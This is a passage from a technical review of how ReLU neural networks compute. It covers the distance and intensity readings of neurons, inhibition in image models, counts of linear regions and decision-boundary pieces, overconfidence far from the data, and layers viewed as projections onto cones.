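| Scaled to 10% | 98.10% | 99.98% |
| Scaled to 1% | 75.33% | 94.76% |
| Capped at 50% of the maximum | 98.14% | 99.60% |
| Capped at 10% of the maximum | 87.56% | 71.05% |
| Shifted by −10% | 96.55% | 86.25% |
| Shifted by +10% | 96.31% | 81.40% |
| Shifted by +25% | 81.60% | 23.43% |

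Oursland concludes that both types of network rely on distances, because small shifts hurt their performance and large changes of scale do not. He attributes the greater sensitivity of the absolute-value networks to the shape of the prototype. An absolute-value unit outputs zero only on its boundary, so any shift changes which inputs it selects, whereas a ReLU unit keeps most of the half-space where it outputs zero.

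The scaling result is weak evidence for this, because a network of pure intensity detectors would withstand scaling just as well. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) and |cz| = c|z|, so scaling all the hidden units by c multiplies their contributions to every logit by c. This cannot change which class has the highest logit unless the output layer has biases, which do not scale. In the two-class example at the start of this report, the input (4, 1) gives A a logit of 2 and B a constant 1. Scaling the hidden outputs to 10% lowers A's logit to 0.2, and the prediction changes to B. Output biases probably also explain the drop at 1%, which Oursland finds puzzling.

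Shifting does not separate the readings either. The AND neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) clearly marks the presence of something by its activity. Its pre-activation ranges from −1 to 1 over the four binary inputs, so shifting it up by 10% of that range adds 0.2, and the neuron then turns on when only one input is active. Scaling it, or capping it at half its maximum, leaves every on-off answer correct. By Oursland's criteria, AND would count as a distance unit.

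The capping results are some evidence against his view. A cap at 10% of the maximum preserves all the differences near zero and removes only those among larger activations. If the networks relied mainly on activations near zero, the cap should do little harm, but it lowers the absolute-value networks' accuracy by 29 percentage points. The significance tests don't help settle the question, because the table for shifts lists a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰ for the unchanged networks, which were supposedly compared with their own baseline and so should show no difference.

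Oursland acknowledges that he cannot rule out the intensity reading, because nobody has precisely defined an "intensity feature". Valle (2025) replies in an open peer review, *Review of: "Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics"*, that the distance reading also needs a clearer definition and that its connection to shifts, scales and caps is unclear. He also found that Oursland's paper describes 784 hidden units where the code has 128, and that the paper gives two formulas for the scale. He considers one hidden layer a narrow basis for claims about modern networks.

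### Networks made to use distances

A second set of experiments, in Oursland's (2025) *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics*, tested the readings by constraining the output layer, which had no biases. The experiments again used MNIST, with 128 hidden units and 20 runs per design. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, rewards a high logit for the correct class and low logits for the others. In the intensity version, a ReLU or an absolute value after the output layer makes every logit zero or positive, so the correct class needs a large output. The distance version then reverses the sign, which makes every logit zero or negative, so the correct class needs an output close to zero.

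The paper gives two sets of test accuracies, one in its main table and one in its discussion:

| Final operation | Correct class needs | Main table | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Large output | 56.31% | 47.20% |
| ReLU, sign reversed | Small output | 96.46% | 94.93% |
| Absolute value | Large output | 95.95% | 95.35% |
| Absolute value, sign reversed | Small output | 92.25% | 90.08% |

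The paper later repeats the main table's figures as the results of 50,000 training passes instead of 5,000, so the lower figures may be the true 5,000-pass results. In both sets, the distance version works with ReLU outputs while the intensity version fails badly. With absolute-value outputs, the intensity version is better. For comparison, ordinary networks without a final operation reached 96.62% with ReLU hidden units and 95.87% with absolute-value ones in the main table.

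Oursland's analysis of the ReLU failure points to a training problem. A third of the output units in the failed networks never came on, and more than half came on for fewer than 5% of inputs. Each digit is the wrong answer for about 90% of the images, and every wrong answer pushes its output down. Once the output is zero for all images, so is the gradient, and training can no longer adjust that unit's weights. Reversing the sign also reverses the push, so the same 90% of images keep the unit on. This would happen whether or not networks have any preference for distances.

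Absolute-value units cannot get stuck in this way, so they give the fairer comparison, and with them the distance version did worse. Oursland suggests that this version's output hyperplanes must pass through many points besides the ideal prototype. To test this, he replaced the linear output layer with one that computes a weighted distance from a single learned point for each class, ‖α ⊙ (x − μ)‖, where α scales each coordinate. Accuracy rose to between 97.3% and 97.6%, and it made no difference whether the correct class had the smallest or the largest distance from its point. This result does not support the idea that networks prefer to mark a class with a small output.

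### The same operations under either reading

The main objection to choosing between the readings is that they describe the same computation. The difference network, for example, has hidden neurons h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), and two classes, "equal" and "different". One output layer could give "equal" the logit 1 − h1 − h2 and "different" the logit 0, so that activity lowers the logit for "equal". Another could give "equal" the logit 1 and "different" the logit h1 + h2, so that activity raises the logit for "different". In both cases, the "equal" logit minus the "different" logit is 1 − h1 − h2. Softmax depends only on this difference, so the two networks give the same probabilities for every input.

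Oursland (2026) concedes in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* that a network "performs the same operations" whether one views its output as a confidence or a distance. He repeats the point in the July 2026 revision of *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (Oursland, 2025). That paper shows that for losses of the form log Σ exp(−d), the gradient for each component is minus its share of responsibility for the input, as in a classical method of fitting clusters. The identity holds for any quantities d, and he notes that it does not depend on reading them as distances.

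Reading a neuron's output as a match or a mismatch becomes more meaningful when the training loss treats that output as a distance. The 2026 paper trains a layer of 64 ReLU units this way on MNIST, without labels. The loss is lower when at least one unit has a small output, and further terms keep the units varied and different from one another. The learned weights looked like digits, and a linear classifier reached 93.4% on the units' outputs, compared with about 92% on the raw pixels. Without the extra terms, all 64 units became inactive. A ReLU's output cannot fall below zero, so outputting zero for every image gives the lowest possible loss, and every unit then "matches" every image. A neuron's silence is therefore informative about an input only if the neuron responds to other inputs.

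Perturbation tests can still show which differences in activation the later layers use, and in which direction. Oursland's caps suggest that differences in the top half of each unit's range hardly affect these networks' predictions, but that some differences between 10% and 50% of the range do affect them. Turning on a neuron that is normally silent for a class, and checking whether the network still predicts that class, would show whether the prediction depends on the silence. None of these results would show whether to call the activation a distance or an intensity.

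Oursland alone wrote all five papers, which are preprints, and no other group seems to have published a replication. Until one does, the accuracies are best treated as results for one small architecture on one easy dataset.

### Two kinds of silence

Neither reading distinguishes a lack of input from inputs that cancel, though both can leave a neuron silent. A neuron that receives the stripe network's output gets zero both for (0, 0), where nothing is active, and for (1, 1), where contributions of +2 and −2 cancel. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to tell such cases apart in image networks, and calls the negative contributions inhibition and the positive ones excitation.

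Inhibition is hard to see with the usual tools. Researchers typically study a feature through its maximally exciting images, which are either the photographs that activate it most or synthetic images optimised to do so. A maximally inhibiting image would instead make the pre-activation as negative as possible, but ReLU clips all negative values to zero, so a very negative value has the same effect as a slightly negative one. Hamblin and colleagues argue that negative weights serve to stop a feature from responding when it otherwise would. Their example is a banana feature that must not respond to a duck's bill.

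Maximally inhibiting images are also hard for people to interpret. In one experiment, 48 participants saw six images that excite a feature, then tried to pick another exciting image and the most inhibiting one from a set of nine. The features came from three layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. Participants found the exciting image well in every layer. They were significantly better at finding the inhibiting image in the first layer than in the two later ones. In the first layer, the inhibiting image is roughly the exciting image with its colours reversed.

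Hamblin and colleagues therefore looked for maximally tense images, which strongly excite and inhibit the same feature. To find them, they multiplied the activation of each neuron in an earlier layer by the gradient of the feature with respect to that activation. The positive products add up to the total excitation E⁺, and the absolute values of the negative products add up to the total inhibition E⁻. In the stripe network, E⁺ and E⁻ are both 2 at (1, 1) and both 0 at (0, 0), although the output is the same at both points.

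The method works only if E⁺ − E⁻ tracks the feature's value. On a linear region, the feature is an affine function of the earlier layer's activations, so the two differ only by that function's constant term. Because the constant can change between regions, the researchers measured the correlation between the two for 20 class logits in several ImageNet models. It was close to 1 for most layers, but lower when they measured contributions from the pixels and in models with batch normalisation, which rescales activations.

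Their main example was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to curves in a particular orientation. Plain patches of colour barely excited or inhibited it. Some tense images contained an exciting curve in one place and an inhibiting curve in another, which a heatmap could show clearly. In others, the excitation and inhibition came from the same place through different channels (sets of neurons that apply the same filter across the image), so a heatmap could not show which channels excited the neuron and which inhibited it.

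Two visualisation techniques address this. The first splits the contributions for one image into positive and negative parts and optimises a separate picture for each, starting from noise or from the original image. One picture shows what excites the feature in that image, and the other shows what inhibits it. The researchers ran the pictures for 20 neurons in each of five layers back through the network and found that the pictures had the intended effects.

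The second technique, the feature attribution atlas, covers many images at once. The researchers selected the 10,000 images with the largest contributions from a set of 100,000, mapped them so that images with similar contributions lay close together, and generated a picture for each part of the map. One InceptionV1 neuron appeared to respond negatively to blurry, low-frequency patterns. The atlas showed where these patterns occurred together with patterns that excited the neuron, and where inhibition therefore kept its activation moderate.

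### When tension comes from interference

A tense image does not always show what a feature is meant to exclude. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, one feature can both excite and inhibit the readout of an unrelated one. Hamblin and colleagues demonstrated this in small networks trained to compute the absolute values of six separate inputs. With 12 hidden neurons, each input contributed only to its own output. With 10, 8 or 6 neurons, inputs also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs, and the two effects largely offset each other. Networks trained on six XOR problems behaved similarly. With enough neurons, an input of (1, 1) produced tension only in its own output, which an OR neuron excited and an AND neuron inhibited. With fewer neurons, the tension spread to the other outputs.

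Nobody knows the correct circuit in a full-sized image network, so the researchers used an indirect test. Interference from one strongly overlapping feature should affect many neurons at once, so the same images should be tense (have large positive and negative contributions) for many of them. For 20 random neurons in each layer of InceptionV1, the researchers divided the number of different images selected by the total number of selections. This ratio was close to 1 in every layer for maximally exciting images, but fell in the deeper layers for tense images. The recurring images usually showed one obvious thing, such as a dog's face, a bird or an emergency vehicle. This fits the interference explanation but does not prove it, because many features might need to exclude a dog's face.

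More direct evidence would come from disabling the negative weights and observing which images a feature then wrongly responds to. *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, an earlier conference abstract by three of the same researchers (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2024), reports "virtual lesioning" experiments of this kind. It presents them as support for the role of inhibition in making features selective, but gives no figures.

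More recent work tends to build inhibition into networks. *Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks* (2024) adds a layer in which the most active neuron at each position suppresses the others. *ConwayNet* (2026) uses inhibition between neighbouring neurons in an MNIST network with ten hidden layers. This inhibition raised a score for the activations' spatial coherence from 0.09 to 0.96. These designs show what imposed inhibition can do, but not how much of the inhibition learned by ordinary networks serves to exclude particular inputs.

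## How do linear regions add up to a decision boundary?

The stripe network for XOR, ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), is small enough to map completely. Its neurons switch on at the lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 + x2 = 1. These lines are parallel, so they cut the plane into three linear regions:

| Region | Neurons on | Output | Where the output is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | neither | 0 | nowhere |
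| 0 < x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | first | x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 = 0.5 |
| x1 + x2 > 1 | both | 2 − x1 − x2 | x1 + x2 = 1.5 |

The fourth pattern, with only the second neuron on, never occurs, because a sum above 1 is also above 0.

Suppose we classify an input as "different" when the network's output is above 0.5 and as "same" otherwise. The decision boundary then consists of the lines x1 + x2 = 0.5 and x1 + x2 = 1.5, with inputs between them classified as "different". No neuron switches on either line. The second neuron switches on the line x1 + x2 = 1, where the output peaks, but crossing that line doesn't change the prediction. The difference network has the same truth table, but its boundary lines, x1 − x2 = 0.5 and x1 − x2 = −0.5, are perpendicular to these.

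### Flat pieces and bends

Every logit is affine within a region, so the difference between two logits is affine too, and it is zero on a line, a plane or a hyperplane. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, write out the part of a region that belongs to class c. If the logit of class k is v_k·x + a_k in that region, the part belonging to c satisfies

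(v_c − v_s)·x + a_c − a_s ≥ 0

for every other class s. The boundary between two classes is therefore a single flat piece inside any one region. It may stop where a third class takes over, but it can bend only where a neuron switches on or off. The exception is a tie across a whole region. With a threshold of 0 instead of 0.5, the stripe network's output would equal the threshold everywhere in the region x1 + x2 ≤ 0.

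In a network with one hidden layer, the weights determine how sharply the boundary bends. When a neuron switches on, it adds its weight vector to v_c − v_s, multiplied by the difference between its output weights for the two classes. In the earlier classifier with neurons h1 and h2, the boundary follows 2x1 − x2 = 2 where only h1 is on, and x1 − 2x2 = 1 where both are on. The change from (2, −1) to (1, −2) is −1 times (1, 1), the weight vector of h2. A neuron with equal output weights for both classes would not bend the boundary between them.

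Croce and colleagues use this flatness to calculate how far an input is from changing class. They compare the distance to the edge of the input's region with the distance to the flat boundary given by the region's formula. In the stripe network, the input (0.4, 0.2) is 0.07 from the line x1 + x2 = 0.5 and 0.28 from the edge of its region. The boundary is closer than the edge, so 0.07 is the exact distance. The input (0.6, 0.2) is 0.21 from the same line but only 0.14 from the edge. A different formula applies beyond the edge, so the calculation shows only that a change smaller than 0.14 keeps the prediction the same.

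### How many regions are possible

For a network with one hidden layer, Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks*, reduce the question to a known problem in geometry: into how many regions can n hyperplanes cut a d-dimensional space? The maximum is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. Three lines in a plane give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions. The first line makes two regions, and the second crosses it to make four. The third crosses both others, which divides it into three segments, and each segment splits one region in two. Three neurons have eight conceivable patterns, so one of them never occurs.

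Hyperplanes reach this maximum unless they line up in a special way, as the stripe network's parallel lines do. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, trained one-layer networks with four inputs and counted their regions. Every run produced 16 regions with 4 neurons, 163 with 8 and 2,517 with 16, exactly matching the formula. Training can move the hyperplanes of such a network but almost never changes the number of regions, so we can't use that number to infer what the network has learned.

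In deeper networks the number of regions does depend on the weights, because a later neuron switches along a bent line. This line is straight inside each region of the earlier layers and bends wherever it crosses an earlier neuron's line. A decision boundary bends for the same reason, since it is where a neuron computing the difference between two logits would switch. Gaines and Bi draw an example with three neurons in the first layer and one in the second. The first layer makes seven regions, and the second-layer neuron's line bends to cross six of them, which brings the total to 13. A fourth neuron in the first layer would have brought the total to at most 11.

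### Folding

Depth can do much more than this. Let x be half the sum x1 + x2, so that the stripe network computes

T(x) = ReLU(2x) − 2 ReLU(2x − 1).

T is a tent. It rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Each half of the interval from 0 to 1 lands on the whole interval, as if T had folded it in the middle and stretched it to its original length. The output can then go through a second copy of T, and so on:

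| Copies of T | Neurons | Linear pieces from 0 to 1 | Where the output is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1/4, 3/4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1/8, 3/8, 5/8, 7/8 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 1/16, 3/16, …, 15/16 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 1,024 points |

Every copy doubles the number of pieces and the number of times the prediction changes. With a single hidden layer, each neuron adds at most one piece, so 1,024 pieces would take 1,023 neurons instead of 20.

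In *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) describe each hidden layer as a folding operation. Taking the absolute value of two coordinates folds the four quadrants of the plane onto one, so anything the later layers compute on that quadrant is repeated in all four. For example, a later neuron that switches at |x1| + |x2| = 1 switches along one straight line in the folded space and along the four sides of a diamond in the original plane.

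Their lower bound counts the copies. Take a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of widths n1 to nL, all at least d. For some choice of weights, it has at least

(⌊n1/d⌋ × … × ⌊n(L−1)/d⌋)^d × [C(nL, 0) + … + C(nL, d)]

regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The first factor is the number of copies that the earlier layers fold together, and the second is the number of regions that the last hidden layer cuts in each copy. With two inputs and three hidden layers of four neurons, the bound is (2 × 2)² × 11 = 176. The same 12 neurons in one layer make at most 79.

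The number of linear pieces along any straight line through the input space also has an upper limit. Each neuron can split each incoming piece at most once, so a layer of n neurons multiplies the number of pieces by at most n + 1. *Expressivity Saturation* proves that the total is at most the product of n + 1 over all hidden layers. For ten layers of two neurons each, this bound is 3¹⁰ = 59,049, well above the tent's 1,024 pieces.

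### What random and trained networks reach

The tent needs carefully chosen weights. In 2019 Boris Hanin and David Rolnick studied networks whose weights are random, as they are before training, and found that the expected number of regions along a fixed path grows only linearly with the number of neurons.

*Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (Özkan and Hirsch, 2026) gives formulas for the average number of linear pieces. With a single input t, a first-layer neuron computes wt + b and switches at t = −b/w. If w and b come from the same normal distribution, b is smaller than w in absolute value half the time, so the switch lies between −1 and 1 with probability 1/2. A layer of 64 neurons therefore has an average of 32 switches in that interval, which divide it into 33 pieces. Neurons in the second and third layers switch about 0.33 and 0.23 times each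 on average. For three layers of 64 neurons, the formula gives 69 pieces, and simulations gave 68.7. The upper bound for the same architecture is 65³ = 274,625.

Trained networks still have far fewer regions than their architecture allows. Gaines and Bi trained networks with four inputs and four hidden layers of 16 neurons to separate three clusters of points, and found about 624,000 regions on average. By Montúfar and colleagues' bound, the same architecture can have more than 42 billion regions with some choice of weights.

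*Expressivity Saturation* finds the same gap by training networks on functions of one input that have a known number of straight pieces. For 16 pieces, the bound allows a network with three hidden layers and as few as five neurons in total, but the smallest network that learned such a function had 144. No network learned a function with 24 or 32 pieces, although the largest had 192 neurons. Networks trained in the ordinary way seem to make little use of folding, even though it is possible in principle.

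Gaines and Bi prove that a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, where d is the input dimension, for any depth and width, with probability 1 over the choice of weights. Two regions share each side, so the average is twice the number of sides divided by the number of regions. For example, three lines that form a triangle divide the plane into seven regions with nine sides, so the average is 18/7, or about 2.6, against a limit of 4.

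They also bound the number of switches between the two regions that are furthest apart, and the bound does not depend on the number of inputs. In the networks with 624,000 regions, this distance was about 76 switches. With five inputs instead of four, the same architecture had about 5 million regions, but any two of them were at most about 71 switches apart.

### Where training puts the regions

The total number of regions also doesn't show where they are. Özkan and Hirsch studied their locations using the Breast Cancer Wisconsin data, which describe 569 tumours by 30 measurements each. They drew straight segments between pairs of tumours and counted how often a neuron switched along each segment, before and after training. They did this for five networks on each of ten splits of the data into training and test sets. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons and reached a test accuracy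 of 97%.

| Segment | Change in switches after training |
|---|---|
| Between two malignant tumours | −24.1% |
| Between two benign tumours | −22.5% |
| Between a malignant and a benign tumour | +18.6% |
| Between random points unrelated to the data | −4.3% |

The first three changes went in the same direction in all 50 networks. In a network with three hidden layers, the effect was larger in the later layers. The number of switches in the third layer fell by 48.5% between malignant tumours and rose by 30.5% between the classes. Training thus moved the switches towards the gap between the classes, where the decision boundary has to be. The result comes from one small dataset, though Özkan and Hirsch cite earlier work that found regions moving towards the decision boundary late in training.

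Gaines and Bi studied classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and found that regions containing training data were more often unbounded than regions in general. The opposite was true in a network that predicted house prices. They suggest that a classifier may use its small regions between the classes and leave much of the data in the outer ones. For the two image datasets, however, they studied only the last few layers, whose inputs were 5 and 10 numbers from an earlier layer instead of pixels.

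### Do more regions mean better classification?

One might expect a harder task to produce more regions. *Expressivity Saturation* tests this with random points in a square that have random labels, so that a network can only memorise them. The networks had three hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the number of points set the difficulty. The counts are averages over five runs:

| Points | Regions before training | Regions after 10,000 passes through the data |
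|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 1,950 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 3,929 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 2,774 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,502 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 452 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 68 |

The number of regions grew with the number of labels to memorise, up to a limit. Beyond that limit, the regions disappeared, and with 10,000 data points the network formed no useful decision boundary.

The difference remains when the networks have had similar amounts of training. A pass through 10,000 points involves 50 times as much training as a pass through 200, so networks with 10,000 points had made roughly as many weight updates after 1,000 passes as networks with 200 points had after 50,000. The networks with 10,000 points had 44 regions at that stage, and those with 200 points had 2,436. The choice of training algorithm matters more. With 5,000 points, replacing the Adam optimiser with plain stochastic gradient descent left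 962 regions instead of 452. The paper still counts this as a collapse, but 962 is only 16% below the number before training. Part of the fall may therefore come from the optimiser rather than the task.

Networks trained without labels are another test. In self-supervised learning, a network learns to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, compared four such methods with an ordinary classifier. SimCLR and MoCo also push the outputs for different images apart, whereas SimSiam and BYOL do not. Counting all the regions of an image network is impractical, so they counted those on a flat two-dimensional slice through three images, one each of the digits 0, 1 and 2. The results for MNIST were:

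| Method | Regions on the slice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 12,817 | 88.0% |
| SimCLR | 4,297 | 83.5% |
| SimSiam | 3,653 | 79.2% |
| BYOL | 3,730 | 67.7% |
| MoCo | 8,731 | 66.4% |

Muthivhi and van Zyl conclude that self-supervised networks reach comparable accuracy with far fewer regions, which fits SimCLR best. They also conclude that region measurements can indicate the quality of what a network has learned. This is doubtful, because MoCo had twice as many regions as SimCLR and was 17 percentage points less accurate. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, the classifier had 78,178 regions and 80.1% accuracy, while a network trained to group images of the same class had 41,413 regions and 82.0% accuracy.

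The region count was more useful as a warning of failure. When researchers removed a part of SimSiam that keeps it from giving the same output for every image, only about 5% of the regions were left after 150 training steps. The usual warning sign, a drop in the spread of the network's outputs, didn't appear until around step 400.

Researchers have also tried to increase and decrease the number of regions near the data. Wei, Qi and Shen (2026), in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, add a penalty early in training that pulls pre-activations towards zero. This tends to move the neurons' switching surfaces closer to the training inputs, and each additional surface that passes near an input creates at least one more region there. On a toy problem, networks trained with the penalty had more regions and were more accurate for most of training. On ImageNet, accuracy rose faster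 at first and ended about the same or slightly higher. But the improvement also appeared in a vision transformer with smooth activations, which their theory does not cover, so the extra regions may not be the cause.

Croce and colleagues instead trained networks to have larger regions. In normally trained networks, regions are so small that an input's distance to the nearest edge guarantees almost nothing. They therefore added a penalty for every training input that lies too close to the edge of its region or to the decision boundary. This made the regions much larger, and the calculation described earlier gave the exact distance to the decision boundary for up to 99% of test inputs, depending on the dataset. Larger regions make a network's predictions easier to guarantee, but smaller ones help it fit fine detail, so the best number of regions depends on the purpose.

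### Counting the pieces of the boundary

A region affects the shape of the decision boundary only if the boundary passes through it, so *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (Piwek, Klukowski and Hu, 2023) proposes counting the flat pieces of the boundary instead of all the regions. The network of ten tents has 1,024 regions between 0 and 1 whatever the threshold. It has 1,024 boundary pieces with a threshold of 0.5 but none with a threshold of 1.5, because its output never exceeds 1 and every input is then in the same class. The stripe network has three regions and two boundary pieces.

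This measure is closer to what a classifier does, but it is also incomplete because it ignores the length of the pieces and how they fit together, as Piwek and colleagues acknowledge. A gentle curve made of 50 nearly aligned pieces counts as 50 and the stripe network's two lines count as only 2, even though a single straight line might classify almost every input the same way as the curve, and no single line could replace the two. Piwek and colleagues also left open how the number of boundary pieces relates to the number of regions during training. The experiments on tumours, random labels and self-supervised networks do not settle this either, because they all counted switches or regions, not boundary pieces.

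### Confidence far from the data

The outermost regions extend to infinity, which is why a ReLU classifier can make near-certain predictions for inputs unlike anything in its training data. The gap between the logits keeps growing along almost any ray from the origin once the ray has entered its last region, as described in the first section. Hein and colleagues prove that each ray has a last region. The number of regions is finite, and a ray that leaves one cannot enter it again because regions are convex.

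Let x be a point on the ray. In the last region, the logit of class k at αx is α(v_k·x) + a_k. Let c be the class with the largest v_k·x. Its softmax confidence is

1 / (1 + Σ exp(−α(v_c − v_k)·x + a_k − a_c)),

where the sum runs over the other classes. Unless two classes have the same vector v in that region, each (v_c − v_k)·x is positive for almost any ray, so every term of the sum shrinks to zero as α grows.

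The stripe network shows both this growth and the exception, a region where the gap stays constant. The network's output is the logit of "different", and the logit of "same" is fixed at 0.5. At (1, 1) the output is 0, and the network classifies the input as "same" with 62% confidence. At (7, 7) the output is −12 and the confidence is 99.9996%, although this input is far from all four points of the XOR table. At (−7, −7) the output is 0 again. Both logits are constant in that region, so the confidence stays at 62%.

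Dividing all logits by a constant before the softmax, a common correction for overconfidence, does not help, because the gap between the logits still grows without limit. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of bell-shaped bumps centred on the training points. Far from the data, every bump is close to zero, so all classes get almost the same probability.

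For ReLU networks, they propose two changes to training. The first, CEDA, adds noise images to the training data and rewards the network for giving all classes equal probability on them. The second, ACET, first alters each noise image, within a limit for each pixel, to make the network as confident as possible, and then trains on the result. The table shows the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, where equal probabilities would give 10%:

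| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Other objects (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Neither method made the networks noticeably worse at their original task. Only ACET withstood the altered noise. Both methods lowered confidence on house numbers but left it almost unchanged on photographs of other objects, which resemble the training images more than noise does.

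Neither method removes the cause, because the trained networks still have unbounded regions. Hein and colleagues multiplied noise images by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. For CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1 after ordinary training and 45.3 after ACET. For CIFAR-100, it was 9.9 with both kinds of training.

Real images have a limited range of pixel values, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. When the researchers clipped the enlarged noise images to that range, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of them. ACET reduced that share to 3.4%. For the networks trained on house numbers, the reduction was smaller, from 99.9% to 50.2%.

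## How do successive layers bring one class together and keep others apart?

Linear regions show where a network's formula changes, but not where the training examples end up after each layer. Following the examples directly is awkward because each layer has its own weights and therefore its own coordinates. *Geometric structure of Deep Learning networks and construction of global L² minimizers* (Chen and Muñoz Ewald, 2023) avoids this problem by rewriting a ReLU layer as a truncation map, which maps the input space to itself, moving some points and leaving others in place.

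### A layer as a movement of points

In the simplest case there are two inputs and two neurons, the weight matrix W is the identity and the biases are zero. The neurons compute ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x2), so we can draw their outputs in the same plane as the inputs. Three clusters of points then move as follows:

| Cluster near | Negative coordinates | Moves to |
|---|---|---|
| (−3, −2) | both | the corner (0, 0) |
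| (2, 3) | neither | stays in place |
| (−1, 4) | x1 | the vertical axis, near (0, 4) |

ReLU maps every point in the first cluster to the origin, so (−3.2, −1.9) and (−2.8, −2.3) become the same point. It moves the third cluster horizontally onto the x2 axis, so the points in that cluster keep their differences in x2 but lose those in x1.

For other weights, the layer does the same thing in tilted coordinates:

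τ(x) = W⁻¹(ReLU(Wx + b) − b)

The formula computes the new coordinates Wx + b, sets the negative ones to zero, and returns to the original coordinates by subtracting b and multiplying by the inverse of W. The layer's ordinary output is Wτ(x) + b, so τ(x) contains all the information that the layer passes on.

The opening example used the neurons h1 = ReLU(2x1 − x2 − 1) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). Its corner is the point where both pre-activations are zero, (2/3, 1/3).

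| Input | Pre-activations | After clipping | τ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 6, 4 | 6, 4 | (4, 1) |
| (1, 3) | −2, 3 | 0, 3 | (5/3, 7/3) |
| (0, 0) | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | (2/3, 1/3) |

The input (1, 3) has moved to the line 2x1 − x2 = 1, on which h1 switches.

A deeper network applies one truncation map after another. The second layer's map uses the combined weights W2W1 and bias W2b1 + b2, which express the layer in terms of the original inputs. Each hidden layer therefore moves points within the input space, and a single affine map at the end turns their final positions into logits.

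This description requires weight matrices of full rank. In a layer no wider than its input, this means that no neuron's weights are a linear combination of the others'. The difference network and the stripe network do not meet this requirement, because in each, one neuron's weights are a multiple of the other's.

### Projection onto a cone

Vallin, Larsson and Larson (2023) independently reached the same description in *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers*. The points where no pre-activation is negative form a polyhedral cone, with flat sides and a tip p where all the pre-activations are zero. A ReLU layer projects every input onto this cone and then applies the affine map Wx + b.

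A point x can be written as x = p + a1v1 + … + anvn, where ai is the pre-activation of neuron i and vi is the step that raises this pre-activation by 1 without changing the others. The projection deletes every term with a negative ai. In the example, v1 = (1/3, −1/3) and v2 = (1/3, 2/3), so (1, 3) = p − 2v1 + 3v2, and deleting −2v1 moves the point to (5/3, 7/3). The point of the cone closest to (1, 3) is (1.8, 2.6). The projection gives a different point because it moves (1, 3) along v1, which is not at a right angle to the cone's side.

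In a layer with three inputs and three neurons, the planes where the neurons switch on or off divide the input space into eight sectors. The layer leaves one sector in place, flattens three onto faces of the cone, squeezes three onto its edges and sends the last to the tip. A layer with ten inputs and ten neurons leaves only one of 1,024 sectors in place. Vallin and colleagues conclude that a stack of such layers contracts data efficiently.

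Contraction can also erase the distinction between classes. If the cluster near (−3, −2) belongs to one class and a cluster near (−6, −1) to another, the layer in the first table sends both to the corner, and no later layer can separate them. Vallin and colleagues therefore state that the projections of the classes must not overlap at any layer of a successful classifier.

A single layer of this kind can produce only a few shapes of decision boundary. For d inputs, d hidden neurons and two classes, Vallin and colleagues prove that the boundary has 2^d − 2^m flat pieces, except for special weights. Here m is the number of negative output weights when the signs are arranged so that the output bias is negative. The opening example, with boundary h1 − h2 − 1 = 0, has d = 2 and m = 1, which gives 4 − 2 = 2 pieces, as found earlier. Apart from stretching, tilting and shifting, only d boundaries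 are possible. The one with the most pieces is always convex, so it cannot bend inwards around a class.

### One class per layer

With more layers, a network can deal with the classes one at a time. In *Interpretable global minima of deep ReLU neural networks on sequentially separable data*, Chen and Muñoz Ewald (2024) construct weights directly, without training, so that each hidden layer collapses one class to a point and leaves everything else where it is.

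Data are sequentially linearly separable if the classes can be ordered so that, for each class in turn, a hyperplane separates it from all the later classes and from the points to which the earlier classes have collapsed. Each hyperplane must pass through a point between the mean of the current class and the average of all the class means.

In the following example, the class means are (0, 0), (3, 2) and (0, 4), and their average is (1, 2). Each class collapses to the midpoint between its own mean and this average:

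| Class | Inputs | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−8, 0), (0, 0), (8, 0) | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
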